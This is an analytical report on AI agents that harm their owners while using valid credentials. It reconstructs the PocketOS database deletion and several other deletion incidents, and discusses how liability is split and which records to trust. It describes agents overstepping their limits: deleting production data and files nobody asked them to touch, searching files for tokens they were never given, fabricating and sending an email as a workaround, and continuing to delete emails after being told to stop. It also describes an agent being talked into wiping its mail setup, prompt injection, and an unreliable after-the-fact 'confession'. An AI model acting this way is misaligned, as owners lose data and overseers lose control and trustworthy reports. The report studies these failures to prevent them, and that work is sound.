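# Owner-harm by AI agents using legitimate credentials: how the harm arises and where liability falls

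## What owner-harm is and who the parties are

Owner-harm is loss that an AI agent causes to the person or organisation it works for. The agent may delete the firm's database, leak its passwords, spend its money or make promises in its name. Zhang and Jiang formally defined the term in *Owner-Harm* (April 2026). They criticised safety tests for agents for mostly measuring whether an agent will help a criminal hurt somebody else.

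An agent can destroy an owner's data without breaking in, because its password or key works and the system carries out its commands as it would an employee's. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two such cases: an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the production database of the firm PocketOS in 2026. An owner who wants compensation then has to explain what went wrong even though every technical check succeeded.

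### How an agent gets to act

A language model produces only text. An agent is a program that uses a language model and turns some of its text into action. The program sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as running a shell command, sending an email or querying a database. The model replies with the name of a tool and its input values, and the program runs the tool and sends the result back as text. This exchange is called a tool call, and it repeats until the model returns a final answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same cycle.

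To delete a customer's data from a cloud host, a program must send a credential with the command. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to the host who is asking. The actions and resources it gives access to are called its scope. Under OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, a user approves a scope and the service issues a token limited to it. Calendar apps have worked this way for years (*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, 2025).

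A calendar app's programmer, though, decided in advance what the app would do with its token. An agent's user states a goal, and the model picks the operations as it goes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, attribute much of the difficulty to this, since two routes to the same goal can access quite different resources. Someone has to set the scope of the agent's access before anyone knows which commands it will send, and sometimes nobody sets it at all. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran their agents on OpenClaw, a free program for personal assistants, and note that on a personal computer it can by default reach every local file, credential and service.

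### Authentication, permission and authority

Suppose an agent uses a credential to order a cloud host to delete a storage volume. Authentication concerns whether the credential is genuine, permission concerns whether the system lets its holder delete volumes, and authority concerns whether the owner agreed that the agent could delete this one. Authority can be far narrower than permission. The host can check authentication and permission against its own records, but it can't see the owner's agreement, which is in a prompt, a job description or somebody's head.

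(Zhou and Zhang use the word "authority" for everything a party may access or bring about, and call the part that a user hands to an agent a "grant". Authority in the sense used here is closest to their grant.)

In the typical case of owner-harm with legitimate credentials, the agent is authenticated and has the technical permissions it needs, but lacks the authority to do what it does. Qu and colleagues built an example in which a user casually asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one, named .env.old, is the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. The file system allowed the deletions, and a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have given the agent a perfect score. Zhou and Zhang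 make the general point that a finished task does not show that the agent stayed within what the user delegated.

Qu and colleagues call such an action overeager. They define it as one that the prompt does not authorise, "explicitly or implicitly", and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. The word "implicitly" matters most, because people rarely list what an agent must leave alone. In paired scenarios that were otherwise identical, Claude Code overstepped in none when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope and in 17.1% when it did not. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up study that tested more combinations of agent and model, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The researchers designed those tasks to bring the behaviour out, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary work.

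Writing the limit down helps but does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, describes tests in which the task was impossible as set. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, the model sometimes wrote one itself, using invented information, and sent it. It kept finding such unapproved workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them.

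An agent may use a credential that the owner never meant it to have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Any valid token it found would have passed authentication, and the service receiving it would have had trouble telling that an agent was using the token. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents today often impersonate their users in a way that outside services cannot detect. The paper recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

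A two-name token improves the record of who acted, but the host still cannot tell from it whether the owner wanted this volume deleted. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that would check each transaction against the organisation's own register of who may do what, and only then issue a single-use credential. Booth and colleagues' open questions include how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. According to Zhou and Zhang, existing industry standards cover authentication and rather coarse scopes.

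An owner can also be harmed when all three answers are yes. For example, the owner names a volume, tells the agent to delete it, confirms, and later discovers that it held the only copy of the customer records. The loss is just as large, but nobody can argue that the agent exceeded its authority, so any complaint has to rest on something else, such as a missing warning or backup.

### The formal definition

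Zhang and Jiang describe an owner partly by a utility function, which is a score for how good a given state of affairs is for that owner. Write *s₀* for the state before the agent acts, *s′* for the state afterwards, and *a₁ … aₙ* for the agent's actions in order. The sequence causes owner-harm to the owner *O* when

$$U_O(s') < U_O(s_0) \;\wedge\; \exists\, a_i : \mathrm{cause}(a_i,\; s_0 \to s')$$

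Owner-harm occurs when the owner is worse off than before and at least one of the agent's actions was a cause, however remote, of the change.

They then define two narrower forms. Harm is direct when the agent is the proximate cause, meaning roughly that nothing important stands between its action and the loss. Harm is indirect when an outsider manipulates the agent into the harmful sequence. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the outsider plants text in a web page, file or email that the agent reads and obeys as an instruction. This works because the model receives the owner's orders and the material it is working on as one stream of text. The outsider doesn't need to steal a password because the agent already has one.

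Direct and indirect harm can overlap. In one of the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who was not the agent's owner sent it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole mail account. It asked the researcher twice for approval, though the researcher had no authority over the owner's mail. After the second approval, it wiped its own mail setup. The owner had to reinstall everything, and the email was still on the mail provider's server. The harm was direct because the agent's command was the proximate cause, and also indirect because an outsider had talked the agent into it. The outsider did this by asking the agent, without hiding an instruction in a document.

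Zhang and Jiang sort owner-harm into eight categories:

- C1, credential leak: passwords, keys or tokens get out.
- C2, infrastructure exposure: the agent misconfigures or reveals networks, cloud policies or internal architecture.
- C3, privacy exposure: personal or confidential business data reaches people with no right to it.
- C4, inner circle leak: client lists, merger talks or strategy get out.
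- C5, asset destruction: the agent irreversibly deletes or corrupts data, settings or other digital assets.
- C6, exfiltration via tools: data leaves through a tool the agent may legitimately use, such as email.
- C7, hijacking: an outsider gains lasting control of the agent.
- C8, unauthorised autonomy: the agent takes a consequential step without the human confirmation it needed.

One incident can fall under several headings. The wiped mail setup is at least C5 and C8.

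### How well the definition holds up

The formula is too broad for deciding who should pay. Suppose a shop tells its agent to spend $2,000 on advertising, the agent buys exactly the advertisements the shop asked for, and nobody clicks on them. The purchase was a cause of the shop's loss, so this counts as owner-harm, although most people would call it an ordinary business loss. The formula has no term for authority or carelessness, even though Zhang and Jiang list the owner's "authorization scope" among the three things a safety system needs information about, along with which resources belong to the owner and whom the owner trusts with them. Their example is a forwarded email, which is harmful only if the owner doesn't trust the recipient.

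It is also too narrow, because it compares the owner's position only with the position before the agent acted. If an agent pays $900 for equipment worth $1,000, its owner is better off by that measure, even if the seller would have taken $600. The owner may still reasonably feel that the agent lost the firm $300.

Qu and colleagues' definition, by contrast, requires a crossed boundary but does not require a loss, so deleting a file that was off limits counts as overeager even if nobody ever misses it. In a dispute over compensation, both the loss and the crossed boundary need to be established, preferably separately.

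The cases behind the categories are a bigger problem for anyone studying legitimate credentials. Zhang and Jiang say that documented incidents support all eight categories, but they attach the label "real case" to only four. Three of those are prompt injections, one against the assistant in the messaging service Slack (C1) and two against Microsoft 365 Copilot (C3 and C6). The fourth, under C8, is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information about a refund. The customer bore the loss until a tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot had only made a statement, without using any credential.

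The remaining four categories rest on what the paper calls patterns. The pattern for C4 is the 2023 episode in which Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and no agent acted in that case. For asset destruction, the category closest to the Replit and PocketOS losses, the paper gives only a generic description of coding agents deleting production folders and names no incident. In March 2026, an agent at Meta made an unauthorised post on an internal forum and exposed operational data for two hours. Of all the incidents in the paper, this one best fits owner-harm, but the list of categories leaves it out.

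The concept is still useful. Zhang and Jiang wanted to name a kind of harm that existing safety tests leave out, and a broad definition is reasonable for that purpose. The eight headings work as a checklist of what an owner can lose, but they don't establish whether the agent had authority or measure how often an agent harms its owner without an outsider's help.

### Who the parties are

Zhang and Jiang define the owner as whoever deploys the agent, grants it access and "bears accountability" for what it does. Different people often fill these roles, and accountability is usually what is in dispute.

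In a hypothetical case, a dental clinic keeps its bookings in a cloud database and pays an IT firm to look after it. The IT firm deploys a coding agent, and a freelance engineer working for the firm writes the task and supplies the access token. One company sells the agent, another trained its model, and a third hosts the database. The agent deletes the bookings. Five parties besides the clinic were involved, and the clinic may have a contract with only one of them.

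The table sets that case beside the wiped mail setup, where one researcher filled three of the roles.

| Role | Meaning from here on | Dental clinic | Wiped mail setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The party whose data, money or systems the agent can reach, and who suffers the loss | The clinic | The researcher who ran the agent |
| Operator | The person or team that sets the task and gives the agent access | The freelance engineer | The same researcher |
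| Deployer | The organisation (or person) under whose authority the agent goes into service | The IT firm | The same researcher |
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | The model company | Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi K2.5 |
| Agent vendor | The company that sells the agent product | The coding-tool company | None; OpenClaw is free, open-source software |
| Platform provider | The company whose service carries out the agent's command | The database host | Fly.io, which hosted the agent's machine |

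The outsider who asked for the deletion is not in the last column. Giving an agent an order does not make someone its operator, because the operator also supplies the agent's access.

One company can even be the owner, deployer, agent vendor and model developer at once. Anthropic was all four when one of its agents misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches, an incident recorded in its internal log of agent mistakes. That left Anthropic with almost no one else to claim against.

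Other writers use these words for different parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" for the party that builds and deploys the agent and holds the account with the "vendor", its term for the company hosting the model. Anthropic distinguishes the operator, typically a business that builds a product on Claude, from the user who types the request. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, outside private life, which is close to the sense in the table. But the Act also uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, importers, distributors and deployers. A clause that makes "the operator" liable for the clinic's lost bookings could therefore mean the freelance engineer in one document, the IT firm in another, and the company that sold the agent in a third.

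## Reconstructing an incident: the PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway gave its own version within days in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Of these two accounts, only Crane's identifies the agent and the model. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

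An inquiry into a loss like this can follow the order of events:

1. the task the agent received
2. the obstacle it met
3. the credential it used
4. the command it sent
5. the check that was absent
6. the damage
7. the recovery

At each step, the investigator notes what happened, whose account supports it, and which record could confirm it. An investigator who starts with the deletion and works outwards tends to treat the earlier steps, where the owner had the most control, as background.

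### The task and the obstacle

According to Crane, the agent was doing "a routine task in our staging environment". Staging is a copy of a system where developers test changes, and production is the live system that customers use. The agent ran into a "credential mismatch", which usually means that one part of a system rejected a password or key sent by another. Crane doesn't say which credentials were involved. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

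The press gave several versions of the task. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) described it as "infrastructure optimisation" and reported that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup's Production Database in 9 Seconds* said the task itself was to fix the credential mismatch. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) included a summary, labelled as AI-generated, that attributed the deletion to a misinterpreted task.

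The differences matter because they change what the agent had authority to do. If someone told it to clean up unused resources, deletion was part of the job and it chose the wrong thing to delete. If someone told it to fix the mismatch, the goal was authorised and the dispute is about the method. In Crane's account, nobody had asked for a deletion or anything like one.

Crane's version is the best supported, though not by much. Business Today attributes the clean-up command to him, but it does not appear in his post. The same article reprints the agent's later statement that "you never asked me to delete anything". Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway would not normally see what a customer types into Cursor, so he was probably relying on Crane. Crane's post does not include the prompt, which would settle the question.

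### The credential

The agent searched for a Railway token, much as Anthropic's agent had done after its login error, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of its services) through Railway's command-line program. It was a bearer token, so Railway would accept it from anyone who sent it.

Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token gave access to far more than domain settings, but they disagree about why. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has narrower tokens and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available, covering everything in the account.

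Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab on environments and resources. Railway's *Public API* describes an account token that covers everything its user can reach, a workspace token for a single workspace, and a project token for one environment within a project. A version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from August 2025 already listed three types of token and warned users not to share the account-wide kind. Crane says Railway's token-creation process gave him no warning of the token's reach. Abdelwahab partly concedes this, writing that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced too broad a token.

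Crane has the stronger argument about operations. Railway's documentation distinguishes these three token types by what they can reach and mentions no token that can change domains but not delete volumes. If the domains belonged to the live service, the narrowest suitable token would have been a project token for production, and nothing in the documentation suggests that Railway would have refused a deletion sent with it. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume. Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed therefore depends on which environment the domain work was in, and neither account gives that detail.

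### The command and the missing checks

The agent sent the deletion request with curl, a program for making web requests from a command line. The request contained the address of Railway's programming interface (API), the token, and the instruction *volumeDelete* with the volume's identifier. Crane and Abdelwahab print the same command, one of the few details on which the two companies' accounts match word for word.

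It is much less clear how a production volume's identifier ended up in that request. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had meant to delete a staging volume and had not checked whether the two environments shared an identifier. Staging and production may have shared a volume, in which case PocketOS's own set-up contributed to the loss, or the agent may have picked the wrong volume. Neither company's account establishes which happened.

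A Railway customer had made much the same mistake eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) wrote that a *volumeDelete* command meant to resolve a conflict between two volumes had deleted the wrong one, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes immediately and permanently. The employee explained that users who delete a volume through Railway's dashboard have 48 hours to undo it and get an email with a restoration link, but that the API bypasses this safeguard. The forum shows no exact date for the reply, but the employee must have written it before Railway changed the command in late April, because it describes the old behaviour as current.

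So at least one person at Railway could describe the gap precisely, and it was a danger to people as well as agents. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, nevertheless told Crane after the deletion that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab explains that the API had always worked this way because automated deployment scripts rely on a command running as soon as Railway has authenticated it. He also calls the route a "legacy endpoint", but Railway's documentation presents the API as its ordinary public one, which also powers the dashboard.

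Cursor could also have provided a check. Crane quotes its documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would damage a production environment. He does not say whether PocketOS had these switched on, or whether its settings let the agent run commands without asking. He also points to a bug in Plan Mode that a Cursor team member acknowledged in December 2025. Plan Mode is supposed to limit an agent to read-only operations until a person approves its plan. The bug is relevant only if PocketOS was using Plan Mode, and Crane doesn't say that it was.

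It is unclear what the nine seconds cover. Crane gives the figure straight after mentioning the single API call, without saying when the nine seconds began. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* applies it to the whole incident "from start to finish", in which case nobody could have been expected to step in. But if the figure covers only the call, the agent searched for a token before the nine seconds began, and someone watching the screen might have had time to stop it.

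### The damage

The volume's backups disappeared along with the volume. Railway had disclosed something close to this in its documentation, where *Backups* lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among the feature's limitations. A customer, tlonny, had raised the problem on Railway's support forum well before the PocketOS deletion, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, worried about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too.

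The most recent copy PocketOS could use was three months old. Crane doesn't say where the company kept it. On the Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up within the past three months were missing from the restored database, though the payment processor Stripe was still billing them.

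Some press figures for the damage are unreliable. Crane said that 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data. OECD and Notebookcheck both report an outage of 30 hours or more, but by the time Crane published, his customers were running again on the old backup, with large gaps. An owner who used the press figure in a claim for lost business would be counting the wait for Railway's answer as downtime.

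### The recovery

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware described the restoration as apparently complete. The lasting loss was much smaller than Crane's first post suggested, but PocketOS and its customers still had a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work. They may also have had to merge the bookings taken on the old backup with the recovered database, though neither account discusses this.

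Railway's explanation of the recovery is incomplete. Abdelwahab writes that the command only made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. But he adds that Railway has fixed this by delaying the deletion of backups, which suggests that the command did more than hide them. He also says Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. These are the most likely source of the recovered data, although he doesn't say so outright. If Railway had these copies, it is odd that it couldn't give Crane a yes or no in 30 hours.

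Railway then changed the API so that volumes deleted through it stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. A reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirmed the two-day grace period. Railway also promised to make each token's scope clearer when a customer creates it. Abdelwahab concludes that the same thing "can't happen moving forward".

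Railway's change covers deleting a volume, but a user can also wipe one, which empties it without removing it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a production volume on 7 May. The reply on Railway's forum offered the 48-hour window only if the user had deleted the old volume. Account-wide tokens also still exist, and an agent that finds one on a disk can use it. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which offers them a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. That would help an agent that uses the server, but the PocketOS agent sent its command straight to the API.

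### The agent's "confession"

Crane later asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action nobody had requested, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treated this reply as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing", and many headlines presented it the same way.

An employee who confesses remembers the event and usually risks something by admitting to it. A language model asked a question like Crane's receives the text of the session so far, ending with the question, and generates a plausible reply. The session text would normally include the deletion command and its result, so the model can describe them accurately. But the program stores no record of the reason for the earlier command, so the model produces an explanation that fits the transcript, much as an outside reader could. An accusing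 question makes a contrite answer more likely, and Crane's post does not quote the question he asked.

The reply is also wrong, or at least overstated, about the agent breaking its rules. The only detailed safety rule it quotes forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of source code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The deletion may well have gone against the spirit of the rule, but it did not break its wording. Notebookcheck reprinted the rule without the word "git", which makes the agent appear to have disobeyed a direct order. The other instruction quoted in the reply is a general one never to guess, written in capitals with an expletive.

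Business Today reported that the agent "did not hallucinate". It also reported that the agent had admitted failing to check an "environment" tag, but the agent's reply, which the article prints, mentions no such tag.

An investigator can still use the agent's confession for leads. They can check the claim that nobody asked for a deletion against the prompt, and the claim that the agent never read Railway's documentation against the list of pages and files it opened. But no record can directly confirm that the agent believed the deletion would affect only staging. Any reasoning the agent wrote out before sending the command would be better evidence, because Crane's question could not have influenced it, but it would also be generated text and might leave out what mattered. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Cursor has its long-running cloud agents "confess" in regular interviews and passes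 the answers to the engineers who maintain the agents' working environment. The engineers can look into a complaint about a broken tool without trusting the agent's account of its motives.

### Which records to trust

The most useful record is the log of tool calls in Cursor, together with the original prompt. A complete log would contain every file the agent opened and every command it ran, with the results and times. It would show where the volume's identifier came from, what the nine seconds measured, and whether anyone clicked to approve the command. Crane published the command and the confession but not the full log.

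The next step is to establish who created the token, when, with what scope, and how it ended up in that file. Railway should be able to supply the first three facts, and PocketOS's file history may show the last.

The investigator also needs the exact wording of the rules the agent was working under on 24 April, including Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions the vendor sends to the model with each task) and PocketOS's project rules. Crane describes the rules in the confession as "consistent with" both, but his description is weaker evidence than the texts themselves. The investigator needs the approval settings as well.

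Railway's audit log is valuable because neither the agent nor PocketOS writes it. According to Railway's *Audit Logs*, each entry gives the type of event, the time, the project and environment affected, and the actor. The actor can only be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's automated system. A command sent with a customer's token would presumably be recorded as a user's, so the log could show that somebody deleted the volume using PocketOS's account without showing that an agent did it. Matching its times against those in Cursor's log would show whether the agent did.

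Railway's API returns the status code 200, which normally signals success, even when it refuses a request. It puts the refusal in the body of the response, so a log that kept only the status codes could make a blocked deletion look the same as a completed one.

Railway keeps audit logs for 48 hours on its free, trial and hobby plans, 30 days on its Pro plan and 18 months on its Enterprise plan. A March 2026 version of *Audit Logs* listed the same periods. Crane doesn't say which plan PocketOS had. On a hobby plan, the entry for a deletion on Friday afternoon would have expired on Sunday, a day before Crane announced the recovery. An owner should therefore export the log on the first day.

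### Where the chain could have broken

Who controlled a link is a separate question from who is to blame for the loss, which is disputed. Some of the measures below would have prevented the deletion, while others would only have made it easier to undo. For example, Railway recommends that customers with a Postgres database supplement their backups with logical dumps, which are exports of the database's contents that the customer controls.

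| Link | Who controlled it | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Task in staging | PocketOS | An instruction to stop and report any login error, if the agent had followed it |
| Credential mismatch | PocketOS, for the set-up; Cursor and Anthropic, for how the agent responds to errors | Matching credentials in staging, or an agent that asked for help |
| Token in an unrelated file | PocketOS | Keeping the token where the agent could not read it |
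| Account-wide scope | PocketOS, which created the token; Railway, which designed the choices | A token limited to staging, or one that could only change domains, if Railway had offered it |
| Choice of a production volume | PocketOS, for how it separated its environments; Cursor and Anthropic, for the agent's selection | Separate volumes and a check of the identifier before deletion |
| Command sent without a human checkpoint | Cursor, for the available controls; PocketOS, for its settings | A pause for a person to approve the command |
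| Immediate deletion through the API | Railway | The 48-hour soft delete that the dashboard already had |
| Backups lost with the volume | Railway, for the design; PocketOS, for keeping its own copies | A recent copy stored outside the volume |
| Slow recovery | Railway | A restoration on Friday evening, which would have spared the rental firms most of Saturday's disruption |

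## Finding the cause when there was no attacker

PocketOS lost its database without being attacked, when its agent sent a correctly formed command with a valid token. With no intruder to trace, investigators have to work out why a program acting for the owner did something the owner didn't want. This is hard because different faults can leave the same evidence, such as an empty folder. The agent may have deleted the wrong thing by mistake, or an earlier instruction may have dropped out of the text the model was working from. The agent may also have deleted files incidentally while doing a small task. Sometimes a person deleted the files and no agent was involved.

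### The wrong target

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data, and had told the agent to repair and test copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project, and it started by clearing out the old one.

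The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look like any other but point to a folder elsewhere on the computer. These junctions pointed to the live project. *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, on volny.centrum.cz, reports that the agent wrote its own clean-up script in Python and included a safeguard against following symbolic links. Symbolic links are a different kind of pointer, and a check for them can miss a junction. The script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files there too, at a combined rate of about 540 a second. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, also attributes the deletions to the script.

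The script also destroyed much of the project's Git data, which developers often rely on to undo mistakes. The surviving Git index still listed 7,221 file paths, but the contents were gone. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a Git repository on the same disk is not an independent backup, because one operation can damage both the files and their history.

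The developer had put the live files off limits, and the agent had tried to keep its script inside the mirror, so a sterner warning would probably not have helped. A dry run that listed each file's real location might have, because it would have shown thousands of paths outside the mirror before the script deleted anything. An investigator would also want to know who created the junctions, which TechRadar doesn't report. If the developer did, the agent mishandled somebody else's unusual set-up, but if an earlier Claude Code session did, the same tool created the junctions and wrote the script that deleted the files.

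The story rests entirely on one person's Reddit post, which has since disappeared from the site. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* put "allegedly" in its headline. The reported figures add up (7,332 and 48,218 make the stated total of 55,550), and anyone with a Windows computer could test the mechanism on a spare folder. The account is credible, but without an outside examination of the logs it remains unconfirmed.

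Another developer, Sebastien Guillemot, lost most of a 700 GB home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files, to a similar mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had asked Claude for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Claude then tested whether the script would recognise the home directory as too dangerous to delete. The script did, but the test's own clean-up step reused a variable name from the test and so deleted the home directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late. He had no daily backup, but he recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources.

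Tom's Hardware suggests that an automatic switch of models contributed. Anthropic's software had flagged the work as risky and moved it from Claude Fable to the older Opus 4.8, which is weaker at coding. Fable might have detected the name clash, but that is a guess that only repeated runs of the same task with both models could support.

### An instruction that stopped having effect

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety and alignment researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her Gmail account. According to TechRadar, she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked as she intended. On her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop.

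TechRadar gives no technical cause, but OpenClaw's design suggests one. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a session grows too long, the program compresses it, typically by replacing older messages with a summary. Shapira and colleagues, whose agents also ran on OpenClaw, note that the program prompts the agent to save important information just before compression. After that, a limit the owner typed into the chat can affect the model only if the agent saved it or the summary includes it. A real inbox could quickly fill the available space while a toy one might never do so, which would explain why Yue's test did not reveal the problem.

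Compression doesn't so easily explain why the agent kept deleting emails after a new order to stop, since that order would have been the most recent text in the session. The program may have held her message until the agent finished its current run of commands. A single command may already have been processing a large batch of emails. Or the model may have received the order and issued more deletions anyway. To tell these apart, an investigator needs three times from the logs: when the message arrived, when the program next sent text to the model, and when the agent issued its next deletion command. The agent ignored the order only if it issued a new deletion after the model had received her message.

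OpenClaw also keeps the agent's operating rules in a set of files that it sends to the model on every turn, so the model still sees those rules after compression. But Shapira and colleagues add that the agent can edit all of these files. An owner can therefore lose a limit set in the chat through compression, or one set in the files because the agent rewrites it.

The wider problem was that Yue's order to stop had to go through the same system that was misbehaving. Shutting down the program or cancelling its access to Gmail would not have depended on the model's response.

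### A small task carried out destructively

William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reproduces the message he found when he came back. The agent had found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, but had not yet corrected it. It had also deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and a year of class notes, and had not restored them.

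Baude posted the exchange on 6 November 2026. When asked what he had told the agent to do, he replied that the task was just to update the page numbers in the old notes, according to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*. He recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* called the agent "rogue" in its headline, but nothing in the story suggests more than a bad mistake.

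Changing page numbers doesn't require deleting anything, and the press accounts don't include the command that deleted the notes. One small clue is that the agent described the lost notes as "top-level", which suggests the command acted on files directly in one folder and spared its subfolders. The agent could have caused this by making working copies in that folder and then cleaning up carelessly, but several other mistakes could have had the same result, and only the log of tool calls would show which one happened. The agent also blamed its "own carelessness", but that apology explains no more than the PocketOS confession did.

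*Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe on Google's developer forum, quotes a similar message from an agent. The agent had tried to delete one conflicting folder but deleted the directory holding the whole web application. It used the command *rd /s /q*, which tells Windows to remove a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. The agent wrote that the command "went rogue", but *rd* removes whatever folder it is given, so the agent more likely passed it the wrong path. The command had been running for more than 16 minutes, so somebody watching could have stopped it, which would have been almost impossible in the 103-second case.

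Deletion was incidental to the task in both jobs. An owner who asks for new page numbers doesn't think to add that the syllabus must be kept. Qu and colleagues set up the same situation in their five-file folder, where the user said nothing about the one important file.

The size of the loss is a poor measure of how badly the agent went wrong. Baude's agent strayed far from a trivial request, but Dropbox limited the harm to a lunchtime scare. Without Dropbox, he could have lost a year of notes to the same command.

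### Wide access, a failed backup and perhaps no agent

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show The Challenge Sverige. Its anonymous sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered the story in English. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The raw footage survived, so the producers could re-edit the season.

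The claim that an AI agent had deleted the season was soon in doubt. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that TV4's news department at first repeated the claim, but that programme director Mia Lindqvist then said it was "not true". By the afternoon of 14 October, Euronews' headline was a question, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). Two days later, Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reported that TV4 attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, Lindqvist had stopped short of ruling AI out. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported on 19 October that TV4's investigation had found human error "with no AI involved".

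The denial is better supported, because it comes from a named executive and a completed investigation, while the opposing account relies on sources that nobody outside Aftonbladet can assess. It isn't conclusive, because TV4 had commissioned the season and was explaining an accident at its own supplier, and Priestley's article quotes TV4 but not Mastiff. "Human error" could normally also cover harm by an agent, since giving an agent far too much access is a human error. Priestley's wording excludes that reading, so the case doesn't belong on a list of confirmed harm by agents.

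As with Railway's audit log, the server's own records might show only whose account made the deletion. An investigator would need to match the deletion to a person's session or to an agent's tool calls before accepting either explanation.

The backup failed in both stories, and that failure explains most of the delay. With a working copy of the edit, Mastiff could have restored the season whether a person or a program had deleted it. The owner of the edit can therefore ask who was responsible for the backup, and when anyone had last tested it, without knowing who or what deleted the season.

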